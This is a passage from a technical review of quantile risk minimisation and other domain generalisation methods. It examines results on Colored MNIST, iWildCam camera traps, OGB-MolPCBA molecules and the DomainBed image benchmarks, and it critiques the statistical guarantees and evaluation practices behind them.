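On Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$, from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds these to 1, so they used the approximation $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\approx\sqrt{-2\ln(1-\alpha)}$, which gives weights of about 14, 22, 32, 39 and 45 on the standard deviation.

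None of these $\alpha$ values is meaningful as a probability. An $\alpha$ of $1-e^{-100}$ would mean that the model may exceed its risk level in one domain out of roughly $10^{43}$, and two training domains provide no evidence for that. As in the regression problem, an $\alpha$ this close to 1 acts only as a penalty weight.

The extreme values are not surprising, because Colored MNIST violates QRM's assumption that training and test domains come from the same population. Its test domain was deliberately chosen to be extreme. The two training values of $c$ have a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the test domain is 10.6 standard deviations below the mean. Under a Gaussian, a domain that extreme has a probability of around $10^{-26}$.

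The task itself does not need such large weights. In the hand-worked version, Gaussian QRM starts to follow shape at an $\alpha$ of about 0.92, and a weight of 5 makes the risks equal. All five values that Eastwood and colleagues tried would give the same model in this version. Real networks may need larger weights because they stop well short of the exact solution and memorising shrinks the differences between the risks.

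### Tuning on the test domain

All the results above 65% depend on settings chosen by looking at the test domain. Krueger and colleagues mark their scores as tuned on the test set and call access to the test domain inappropriate for this kind of research. Eastwood and colleagues used part of the test domain as a validation set and chose the ranges of their settings based on test performance, which they say is hard to avoid on this dataset.

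Choosing models with test-domain data is hard to avoid because the usual alternative, validation data from the training domains, favours classifiers that use colour. On that data, a classifier that uses colour averages 85% accuracy, and one that uses shape averages 75%. Even in the worse of the two domains, the colour classifier is more accurate, by 80% to 75%. A developer could instead choose the model with the most even risks, but would then rely on the assumption that the experiment is meant to test.

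DomainBed, a benchmark suite for domain generalisation, includes a version of the task. With validation data from the training domains, Krueger and colleagues report 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. Each figure is an average over three experiments, with a different domain as the test domain each time, so a score near 50% need not mean guessing. When the 10% domain is among the training domains, colour is nearly useless on average and even ERM should learn shape. A method that scored 75% in those two experiments and 10% in the third would average 53%. Most likely, all three methods succeed in the two easier experiments and fail completely in the third.

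Tuning explains only part of the penalties' advantage. In the comparison by Eastwood and colleagues, ERM and group DRO had the same access to the test domain, and no setting got them above 30%. The penalties therefore make a solution available that the other two objectives do not. Other methods can also find it without penalising differences between domains. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs and uses no domain labels, reached 70.3% after ERM pretraining, slightly more than IRM.

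Krueger and colleagues used a better design for a set of simulated robotics tasks. They gave the controller a noisy reading of the robot's state and a cleaner copy of part of that state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. They tuned the penalties on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and used the same settings on two others, a walking robot and a spinning finger. Over ten runs, V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. A developer could tune a penalty the same way, but only with a similar task for which the shift is already known.

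## Camera traps and molecules: minimising a quantile of the risk

Quantile risk minimisation is meant for problems with many training domains and test domains of the same kind. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, and its test domain reverses the pattern they share. Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that come closer to the intended setting. One of them, iWildCam, contains photographs from camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild to record animals. A classifier has to name the animal from a list of 182 species. Each camera is a domain with its own background, lighting and mix of animals. There are 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The other dataset consists of molecules and has tens of thousands of domains.

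### A promise about the next camera

Suppose that a developer picks cameras at random from a large population, trains a model on their photographs, and then uses it at one more random camera from the same population. For any fixed model $f$, the risk at the new camera is a random draw from the model's risk distribution. The definition of the $\alpha$-quantile then gives

$$\Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le F_f^{-1}(\alpha)\big)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

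The $\alpha$-quantile is therefore an upper limit on the new camera's risk that holds with probability at least $\alpha$. Training with QRM aims for the model with the lowest such limit. If the limit is 0.4 at $\alpha=0.9$, the developer can expect a risk of 0.4 or less at nine out of ten new cameras.

This argument requires only an assumption about how the domains were chosen, not a description of how cameras can differ. QRM uses the spread of the training risks to estimate how bad a new domain is likely to be. But it gives no guarantee for the remaining share $1-\alpha$ of domains, where the risk could be of any size.

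### EQRM step by step

Nobody knows a model's true risk distribution, so EQRM estimates it from the $m$ training domains. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss $R_i$ on each domain.
2. Compute the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of these risks (dividing by $m-1$) and set the bandwidth to $h=\left(\frac{4}{3m}\right)^{0.2}\hat\sigma$.
3. Replace each risk with a normal curve that is centred on it and has standard deviation $h$, and average the $m$ curves. The estimated share of domains with a risk of at most $x$ is then
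$$\hat F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-R_i}{h}\right).$$
4. Find the value $q$ at which $\hat F(q)=\alpha$ by bisection. The search starts from an interval that must contain $q$, which runs from $R_{\min}+h\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ to $R_{\max}+h\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. It halves this interval 32 times, always keeping the half that contains $q$.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers $q$: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta q$.

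Step 3 is kernel density estimation, a standard way to turn a few observations into a smooth distribution. The bandwidth, which sets how far each observation spreads, is 0.77 standard deviations with five domains and 0.35 with 243, because more data need less smoothing.

With few domains, smoothing can change which model is selected. In the opening comparison, model A had risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.3, and model B had a risk of 0.5 in all five domains. Counting domains gave A a 0.8-quantile of 0.3, so QRM selected A. A kernel estimate, with a bandwidth of 0.39 for A, raises A's 0.8-quantile to 0.89. B's risks have no spread, so its quantile is still 0.5, and EQRM selects B, as it does for any $\alpha$ above about 0.64.

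### Mass beyond the worst training risk

Half of the normal curve centred on the largest training risk lies above that risk, so the estimate always assigns a probability of at least $1/(2m)$ to domains worse than any in training. For model A, it assigns 10% to risks above 1.3, where counting domains would assign none, and the 0.99-quantile is 1.94.

How far the tail extends depends on the rule for the bandwidth. The rule in step 2 would be best if the risks were normally distributed, and Eastwood and colleagues found that it performed well. They got very good results with Silverman's rule, which uses the smaller of the standard deviation and a measure based on the middle half of the risks. A third rule, based on the median distance between risks, performed poorly. Silverman's rule would cut model A's bandwidth to 0.11 and its 0.99-quantile to 1.48. We cannot tell from the data whether 1.48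 or 1.94 is nearer the truth, because no training domain has a risk above 1.3.

The rule in step 2 also has a theoretical advantage. Its bandwidth reaches zero only when all the risks are equal. Eastwood and colleagues need this property to prove that EQRM equalises the risks as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Under Silverman's rule, the bandwidth can be zero while a few domains still have much higher risks than the rest.

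Step 5 shows what all this does to training. The gradient of $q$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the domain risks, and differentiating $\hat F(q)=\alpha$ gives the weights

$$v_i=w_i+\frac{c\,\bar z}{(m-1)\,\hat\sigma}\,(R_i-\bar R),\qquad w_i=\frac{\varphi(z_i)}{\sum_j\varphi(z_j)},\qquad z_i=\frac{q-R_i}{h}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, $c$ is $(4/(3m))^{0.2}$, $\bar R$ is the mean risk and $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$ weighted by $w_i$. The term $w_i$ is larger for domains with risks closer to $q$. The other term arises because a change in any risk also changes the bandwidth. When $\bar z$ is positive, this second term moves weight from domains with below-average risks to domains with above-average risks. The weights for model A are as follows.

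| Domain risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Weight at $\alpha=0.99$ | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 1.56 |

At 0.8, EQRM resembles a softer group DRO, with most of the weight on the worst domain. At 0.99, the four easier domains have negative weights, so raising their risks would lower the objective. EQRM can therefore level down, as MM-REx can when its minimum weight is negative. Eastwood and colleagues report that EQRM's loss and gradients tend to be much larger than those of other methods after initial training with ERM, and that it often needs a lower learning rate. Large weights of opposite sign may explain this.

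### How many domains the promise needs

The promise about new domains holds for the true quantile, while EQRM minimises an estimate of it. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound on the difference. In its simplified form, with $m$ domains and $n$ examples in each, it holds with high probability that

$$\sup_{f}\Big|F_f^{-1}(\alpha-\epsilon_2)-\hat F_f^{-1}(\alpha)\Big|\le\epsilon_1,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and $\epsilon_2$ shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. In plain words, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile is close to the true quantile at a slightly lower level. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon_2$ is 0.05, the risk limit that EQRM reports may hold in only 85% of new domains, and even there the risk may exceed it by $\epsilon_1$. More photographs per camera reduce $\epsilon_1$ but do nothing for $\epsilon_2$, which only more cameras can reduce.

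The full version of the theorem allows a rough calculation of how many. For the kernel estimate, the probability of failure from having too few domains is at most

$$8\,\mathcal N\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/64},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the part of $\epsilon_2$ due to chance and $\mathcal N$ measures how many different risk distributions the candidate models can produce. The rest of $\epsilon_2$ is a bias from the smoothing. A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but increases $\mathcal N$.

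Even with no bias and $\mathcal N$ at its minimum of 1, keeping this probability to 5% with $\epsilon=0.05$ requires about 130,000 domains. With iWildCam's 243 cameras, $\epsilon$ would have to be 1.16, and since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee. It therefore doesn't show that $\alpha=0.9$ corresponds to 90% of cameras, though bounds of this kind are usually very loose and EQRM may do much better in practice.

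The difficulty arises partly because the bound has to cover every model that training might select. Training searches for a model with a low estimated quantile, and some models have a low estimate only by luck. For a single model chosen in advance, 243 random domains are enough to estimate the share of domains below any risk level to within 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This follows from a standard inequality that Eastwood and colleagues use in their proof. A developer who wants to rely on a stated $\alpha$ should therefore check it on domains not used in training.

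High values of $\alpha$ are harder to estimate because bad domains are rare. Ten random domains have a 90% chance of including none of the worst 1%, and 299 are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. Without one, the estimated 0.99-quantile depends almost entirely on the tail added by smoothing. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the model is, but "with a less precise interpretation".

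### Results on iWildCam

Eastwood and colleagues trained EQRM at five values of $\alpha$ and measured each model's risk at the 48 test cameras. The table includes CORAL, a method for matching feature statistics across domains.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 0.9-quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
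| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.25$ | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Compared with ERM, EQRM at 0.9 lowers the 0.9-quantile of the risk by a third, and EQRM at 0.99 lowers the worst camera's risk by about a third. Group DRO, which trains for the worst domain, has a higher risk than ERM even at the worst test camera. This may be because the worst training cameras have problems that no model can fix, such as dirt on the lens, and the network learns little from them about other cameras.

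Unlike in the regression problem, the average also improved, falling by a quarter, even though ERM minimises the average in training. Eastwood and colleagues offer two explanations. With only 48 test cameras, the sample may differ by chance from the training cameras. The test cameras may also not be random draws from the same population, since test domains in WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes iWildCam, tend to be harder than the training domains. A model trained to do well on difficult cameras would then have an advantage on average too. But the second explanation also weakens the evidence for QRM, because the method's promise depends on the training and test domains being random draws from the same population.

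A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that EQRM weights all cameras in a batch equally, whereas ERM gives more weight to cameras with many photographs. Equal weighting suits a test that averages over cameras. Training ERM with equal weight on every camera would show how much of the improvement comes from this difference.

EQRM at 0.99 made the risks more even, but it raised the risk at the easiest camera eightfold, from 0.015 with ERM to 0.12. Few users would mind this increase, because the risk started so low.

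### Does each value of $\alpha$ hit its own target?

If EQRM works as intended, the model trained at a given $\alpha$ should have the lowest risk at that quantile. Eastwood and colleagues say that this tends to happen. Among the five EQRM models, it held at 0.9 and 0.99, but at 0.5 and 0.75 the model trained for 0.9 did better than the matching models. At 0.25, the matching model was the worst of the five. Its 0.25-quantile was 0.46, above ERM's 0.42, and its median was more than three times ERM's. The worst camera's risk also does not fall steadily as $\alpha$ increases, and is higher for the model trained at 0.75 than for the one trained at 0.5.

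An exact match is unlikely given how the experiment was run. Each batch contained 32 photographs from eight cameras, about four per camera. If each step estimates the quantile from its own batch, as is usual for large networks, the estimated 0.99-quantile always lies about one standard deviation or more above the largest of the eight risks. Each risk is the average loss on about four photographs, which varies greatly by chance even for the same camera. So what EQRM minimised in each step was only loosely related to the 0.99-quantile over cameras. In effect, $\alpha$ set how strongly training favoured the cameras with the highest losses in each batch.

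The results also don't show whether the risk limit that EQRM estimated from the training cameras held on the test cameras as often as promised. Checking this would require the limit itself and the share of test cameras that stayed within it. The published tables give only the quantiles of the test risks, which are enough to compare the models but not to check the limit.

### How far to trust the comparison

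All the EQRM models started from a network that Eastwood and colleagues had trained with ERM for 12 passes through the data. They do not report a run that continued with ERM and used the same search over learning rates, so some of the improvement over ERM may come from longer training. The objective matters too, because the model for $\alpha=0.25$ started from the same network and ended far worse. They also do not mention giving IRM and group DRO this ERM pretraining, which had helped IRM a good deal on Colored MNIST, so the comparison with those two methods is less reliable than the one with ERM.

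The top quantiles depend on very few cameras. The worst risk comes from a single camera, and the 0.99-quantile lies between the worst and second-worst risks. The 0.9-quantile is only somewhat more reliable. If exactly 10% of all cameras had risks above some level, a random sample of 48 would contain about five of them, and anywhere from one to nine would be unsurprising. Eastwood and colleagues give no uncertainties for these results, although they do for Colored MNIST. A fall in the worst risk from 5.25 to 3.55 could therefore be specific to one camera or one training run. The fall in the 0.9-quantile is better evidence because it appears in four of the five EQRM models.

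A model can lower its risk without making fewer mistakes. Averaged over cameras, ERM classified 71.5% of the test photographs correctly and EQRM at 0.99 classified 71.3%, although EQRM's mean risk was a quarter lower. This is most likely because EQRM's mistakes were less confident. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a model can lower its worst risks a good deal by making less confident predictions. A model that gave all 182 species the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 5.20 at every camera, slightly lower than ERM's at its worst camera.

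Less overconfidence helps someone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which photographs a person should check, but it makes no difference to someone who only counts animals. A simple comparison would be to make ERM's predictions less confident by a fixed amount, chosen on validation data, and see how much of EQRM's advantage remains.

Accuracy improved somewhat at other values of $\alpha$, to 73.5% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 73.3% at $\alpha=0.9$. The macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each species and counts rare species as much as common ones, rose from ERM's 30.6 to 33.8 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 32.9 at $\alpha=0.9$. The median ($\alpha=0.5$), the least cautious of the useful settings, gave the best results on both measures.

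Eastwood and colleagues also compare accuracy at new cameras with accuracy on new photographs from the training cameras. Accuracy at the new cameras was 5.5 points lower for ERM and on average 2.4 points lower for EQRM. That average includes the failed model at $\alpha=0.25$, which was 54% accurate at the training cameras and happened to do 4 points better at the new ones. Without that model, the average drop for EQRM is 4.0 points. The drop at $\alpha=0.99$ is 5.3 points, almost the same as for ERM.

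### Molecules

OGB-MolPCBA is a collection of molecules whose biological activity the model has to predict. Each domain is a group of molecules with the same core structure. The dataset has 44,930 domains for training and 43,793 for testing, far more than any other dataset considered so far, so it seems ideal for estimating quantiles.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Worst domain |
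|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

The table leaves out the other methods because their published numbers cannot be right. The molecule quantiles that Eastwood and colleagues give for IRM and group DRO are identical to the camera-trap quantiles, and they are inconsistent with the means beside them. IRM is listed with a mean risk of 0.073 and a 0.25-quantile of 0.52, but that quantile would put three quarters of the domains at a risk of at least 0.52, and the mean would then be at least 0.39. CORAL's row has the same problem. The NeurIPS version repeats these numbers, so the molecule results support only a comparison between EQRM and ERM.

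In that comparison, EQRM at 0.99 more than halves the worst risk and raises the mean risk by about 4%, but the worst risk belongs to one domain out of 43,793. The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, and averages over fewer molecules vary more, so the worst domain is probably one of the smallest. It may be a single molecule on which ERM was confidently wrong. A chemist would learn little from hearing that one molecule's loss had fallen from 16 to 7, whereas Group DRO's results on Waterbirds concerned a group with a meaningful description, waterbirds on land.

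The rest of the distribution hardly changed. The risk fell from 0.13 to 0.11 at the 0.9-quantile and from 0.49 to 0.46 at the 0.99-quantile. Average precision, the standard measure for this dataset, was 27.3 for ERM and 27.4 for EQRM at 0.99.

EQRM at 0.99 has a higher mean risk than ERM, even though its risk is no higher at any quantile that Eastwood and colleagues report. Some domains between those quantiles must have become worse, unless the mean is taken over molecules instead of domains. They are most likely in the worst 1%, a group of about 440 domains where EQRM's risks could lie anywhere between 0.46 and 7.16. The single worst domain may therefore have improved while the worst 1% as a whole got worse. The superquantile at 0.99, the average over exactly those domains, would show whether this happened, but the tables do not include it.

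### Reporting quantiles

The distribution of a model's risk across domains is useful for testing any model, whether or not it was trained with EQRM. Eastwood and colleagues propose that researchers publish this distribution for the test domains instead of only an average or a worst case. A curve of the distribution shows the share of domains in which the risk stays below each level, so a hospital that can tolerate a certain risk can read off how often a model would exceed it.

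IRM's results on iWildCam show why it is worthwhile to report several quantiles of the risk instead of a single number. IRM is clearly worse than ERM by mean, median or worst risk, but its 0.75-quantile is lower (1.86 compared with 2.25), and so is its 0.9-quantile (2.36 compared with 2.73). IRM did better than ERM on moderately difficult cameras and much worse on the most difficult ones.

Eastwood and colleagues suggest that specialised methods often seem no better than ERM because benchmarks report only averages. The evidence for this is mixed. The molecule averages hide a large change at the worst domain, but on iWildCam the average already shows EQRM's advantage. Group DRO performs poorly there on most measures, including the worst case it was designed for. Reporting quantiles requires many test domains. A benchmark with four domains has no meaningful 0.9-quantile, and even 48 domains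 are too few for the 0.99-quantile.

### Are domains independent draws?

The probability in QRM's guarantee comes from the random choice of domains. If a shared factor makes some training domains alike, they provide less information than the same number of independent domains. For example, suppose 100 hospitals belong to ten chains of ten, and the risks of any two hospitals in the same chain have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average risk, the 100 hospitals provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones, by the usual formula $100/(1+9\times0.5)$.

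Eastwood and colleagues recommend deliberately sampling domains, as in their example of 100 randomly chosen US hospitals. This answers the objection better than it may seem to, because random draws from a complete list are independent, or very nearly so, even if the hospitals share owners and suppliers. The randomness comes from the selection, so the guarantee applies to the hospitals on that list.

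A sample of 100 hospitals would be enough for a rough estimate at $\alpha=0.9$, where about ten of them would have risks above the true quantile. It would be too small at $\alpha=0.99$, where there is a 37% chance that none would. The promise is also about hospitals, not patients, so a small clinic counts as much as a large city hospital unless the developer samples hospitals in proportion to their size.

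Random sampling cannot help with domains that are not on the list. Eastwood and colleagues mention new hospitals as a weakness, and existing hospitals also change when they buy new scanners or treat different patients. They suggest that future methods could use knowledge of how domains depend on each other, for example over time. They defend the assumption of random sampling by arguing that the alternatives are worse, because other methods rely on claims about the type of shift that nobody can check. This is reasonable where random sampling is feasible. For example, the owner of a thousand camera traps could label photographs from a random hundred of them. It is not feasible for a company that sells a model to unknown customers, because the company has no list to sample from.

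Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*. Following earlier work on the foundations of probability, they argue that assuming a distribution over domains amounts to assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. This is correct in the sense that, if domains are random draws, picking a domain and then an example from it amounts to sampling from a single distribution, which new data also come from. But QRM still differs from ERM because it takes into account how a model's risk varies between domains, not only its average. The objection does show that QRM can deal only with shifts of a kind already present among the training domains.

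### Choosing $\alpha$, and who should choose it

In principle, whoever bears the consequences should choose $\alpha$. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that in medicine a person could specify the required level directly. In their own experiments, however, they treated $\alpha$ as a setting to tune, much like the penalty weight in V-REx. On the DomainBed image benchmarks, they drew values between 0.5 and 0.99 at random and chose among them using validation results. On Colored MNIST, the values were too extreme to describe any real share of domains.

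Singh and colleagues think developers often cannot make this choice well, because they do not know who will use the model or where. In their example, an engineer trains a model for doctors' software on data from hospitals across Europe, without knowing whether a given doctor will work in Europe or elsewhere. A doctor at a hospital similar to those in the training data may want the best average performance, while one in a setting unlike those hospitals may prefer protection against the worst case. If the engineer guesses in advance, the model will not suit some of the doctors.

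Their framework starts with what one can conclude without choosing. Given a set of distributions that might arise in use, one model is preferable to another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution in the set. If the set contains the domains of the five-domain example and all their mixtures, models A and B are both preferable to model C, which had a risk of 1.3 everywhere. The rule does not rank A against B, since A is better in four domains and worse in the fifth. It therefore rules out levelling down without any benefit, but does not settle the trade-off between the typical domain and the worst one.

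Singh and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who picks the level of risk aversion when the model is in use. Their method trains the model for a continuous range of levels. Their main example of such a range is the superquantile, which suits an adjustable setting better than the quantile because it changes smoothly with the level. To offer the same choice with EQRM, a developer would have to train a separate model for each $\alpha$, as Eastwood and colleagues did, and give the user all of them.

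Singh and colleagues hold that collecting more data cannot remove uncertainty about where a model will be used, while Eastwood and colleagues want to collect data from a random sample of those places. Which group is right depends on whether anyone can list the places beforehand. Choosing a sensible level of caution for an adjustable model is also difficult for the doctor. She needs to know how much average performance she would lose with each increase in caution, and the engineer can measure that loss only at the European hospitals.

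## DomainBed: image benchmarks with few domains

Most image datasets used to compare domain generalisation methods have only four or six domains, far fewer than iWildCam has cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, put seven such datasets into one software suite, DomainBed, because published results had become impossible to compare. Researchers introduced new methods every year but used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Some did not report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data to choose them.

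Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST, one with coloured and one with rotated digits. The other five are closer to real use:

| Dataset | Domains |
|---|---|
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| TerraIncognita | Camera traps at four locations |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

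### Hiding one domain at a time

The protocol has five steps:

1. Hide one domain and train on the others, keeping back 20% of each domain's data for choosing settings.
2. Train 20 models, each with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and any penalty weight.
3. Select one of the 20 models and measure its accuracy in the hidden domain.
4. Do the same with every other domain hidden in turn, and average the accuracies.
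5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices, to see how much the result varies.

Step 3 needs a rule for selecting the model, and DomainBed offers three. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on data held back from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains extra models, leaving out each training domain in turn, and picks the settings that do best on the left-out domains. The oracle rule picks the model using data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to compare methods, and they allow only one evaluation per setting, at the end of training. They also argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, since any such rule depends on an assumption about how new domains resemble the old ones.

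The next table gives their average accuracies, in per cent, over the five datasets above. CORAL trains the network so that its features have the same means and covariances in every domain.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 63.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 62.9 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Oracle | 65.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 65.6 |

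Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods. None beat ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than one point under any of the three rules. IRM did slightly better than ERM under the oracle rule, but only because of Colored MNIST.

On four datasets, their ERM also beat the best results they had found in earlier publications, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Augmentation means altering the training images at random, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours. It can remove a spurious feature without a special training objective. Training on several tints of each image, for example, makes the network less likely to rely on tint.

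### EQRM and V-REx under the same protocol

Two years later, Eastwood and colleagues ran EQRM on the five datasets with training-domain validation. They took the other methods' scores from DomainBed's updated tables.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
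| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| EQRM | 77.8 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 64.1 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |

EQRM is 0.8 points ahead of ERM, about twice the standard error of the difference. But between the two editions of the tables, ERM's average fell from 63.8 to 63.3, and CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.3 points to 1.3. Rerunning the benchmark, perhaps with small changes to the code, can therefore change the results by about as much as EQRM's lead.

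The poor averages for IRM, group DRO and V-REx come mostly from DomainNet, where each is at least 7 points behind ERM. On the other four datasets, V-REx averages 69.0 and ERM 68.9. These methods may do badly on DomainNet because its domains differ so much in difficulty. Quick drawings are far harder to recognise than photographs, so an objective that concentrates on the worst domain, or penalises unequal risks, may lose a lot of accuracy on photographs while gaining little on drawings.

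EQRM did not show this loss, possibly because it changes an ERM model only a little. By default, Eastwood and colleagues trained with ERM for 2,500 steps and then switched to EQRM with a learning rate of one millionth. They say that lowering the learning rate after ERM training seems to stabilise these methods in general. They copied ERM's scores from the existing tables, so the ERM baseline had no such second stage, and part of EQRM's lead may come from the lower learning rate.

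### The hardest domain in each dataset

Eastwood and colleagues suspect that averages hide the benefits of methods designed for bad domains. The next table is a rough test of this, using their results for the hardest hidden domain in each dataset. Within each dataset, the same domain is hardest for all six methods. The averages in the last column are this report's own calculation.

| Method | VLCS: LabelMe photographs | PACS: sketches | Office-Home: clip art | TerraIncognita: location 46 | DomainNet: quick drawings | Average |
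|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.3 | 79.3 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 12.2 | 48.8 |
| IRM | 64.9 | 76.1 | 52.2 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 48.7 |
| Group DRO | 63.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 | 36.4 | 9.3 | 48.0 |
| V-REx | 64.4 | 77.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 10.9 | 48.9 |
| EQRM | 63.7 | 80.8 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 12.9 | 50.4 |
| CORAL | 66.1 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 50.5 |

EQRM's lead over ERM is about twice as large here as in the ordinary average, so the average understates its gain. But CORAL gains just as much, though its objective does not refer to bad domains. Group DRO, which trains for the worst domain, has the lowest score of the six.

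IRM and V-REx are well behind ERM on average but match it in the hardest domains. Most of this narrowing is a floor effect in DomainNet, where ERM recognises only 12.2% of the quick drawings, so another method cannot fall far below it. Without DomainNet, V-REx leads ERM by 0.1 points on average and 0.5 in the hardest domains, so the average hides only a very small gain.

A more basic problem with reading these numbers as a tail is that each hidden domain has its own trained model. The model tested on sketches learned from photographs, art and cartoons, while the model tested on photographs learned from art, cartoons and sketches. The worst score therefore identifies the kind of picture that is hardest to handle without training on it. QRM is about how badly a single model does across many new domains, which this score does not measure. Eastwood and colleagues themselves say that four or six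 domains are too few for a meaningful comparison of quantiles.

### What three training risks are worth

The shortage of domains also affects training. When one of four domains is held out, V-REx has to estimate a variance, and EQRM a quantile, from three risks. On DomainNet, they have five risks.

If a model's risks over all possible domains follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three randomly drawn risks has a 95% chance of lying between 0.16 and 1.92 times the true value. The range narrows to 0.35 to 1.67 with five risks, and to roughly 0.91 to 1.09 with iWildCam's 243 cameras. A V-REx penalty computed from three domains may therefore be near zero even when the model's risk varies greatly across other domains.

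The largest of three risks is also a poor estimate of the worst-case risk. If the domains are random draws and the model is fixed in advance, a fourth domain has a one in four chance of having a higher risk than all three. Training on the three domains raises that chance, because it selects a model that does well on them.

There is a 73% chance that three random domains include none from the worst tenth. When that happens, EQRM's estimate of the 0.9-quantile depends mostly on the smoothing. For example, if the three risks are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, EQRM's usual bandwidth gives a 0.9-quantile of 0.71 and a 0.99-quantile of 0.92. Both are higher than any of the three risks, so here too $\alpha$ works mainly as a penalty on spread.

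Model selection then weakens the objective's effect. If a strong penalty improves robustness but lowers accuracy in the training domains, as it did on Colored MNIST, training-domain validation will select a weaker penalty, and so a model closer to the one ERM produces.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, describe the problem of estimating variance in general terms. They start from a standard inequality. For any risk distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a new domain's risk is at most

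$$\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}\;\sigma$$

with probability at least $1-\kappa$. For nine domains in ten, the limit is three standard deviations above the mean. This looks like a justification for V-REx, but $\sigma$ is the spread over all domains, and Li and colleagues point out that reducing the variance in the training domains need not reduce it.

They therefore replace $\sigma$ with an upper bound. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the mean risk is at most $A$, then $\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt A$. The resulting limit depends only on $A$, so they conclude that whatever works for the average should also work for the worst case. But the replacement ignores how models differ in spread, and spread is what V-REx and EQRM try to reduce. The limit is also very loose. At $\kappa=0.1$, it exceeds 1 once $A$ is above about 9%, and so excludes nothing.

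### Can any method beat ERM?

A later version of the same work goes further. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, which they revised in 2024, argue that no method can do substantially better than ERM in several common settings. They judge a method by its excess risk, which is the gap between its average risk over all domains and that of the best model available. With $m$ training domains and $n$ examples in each, they prove that ERM's excess risk is at most of the order

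$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

More photographs per domain reduce only the first term. On the hardest problem of the same kind, every method's excess risk is provably at least of this order.

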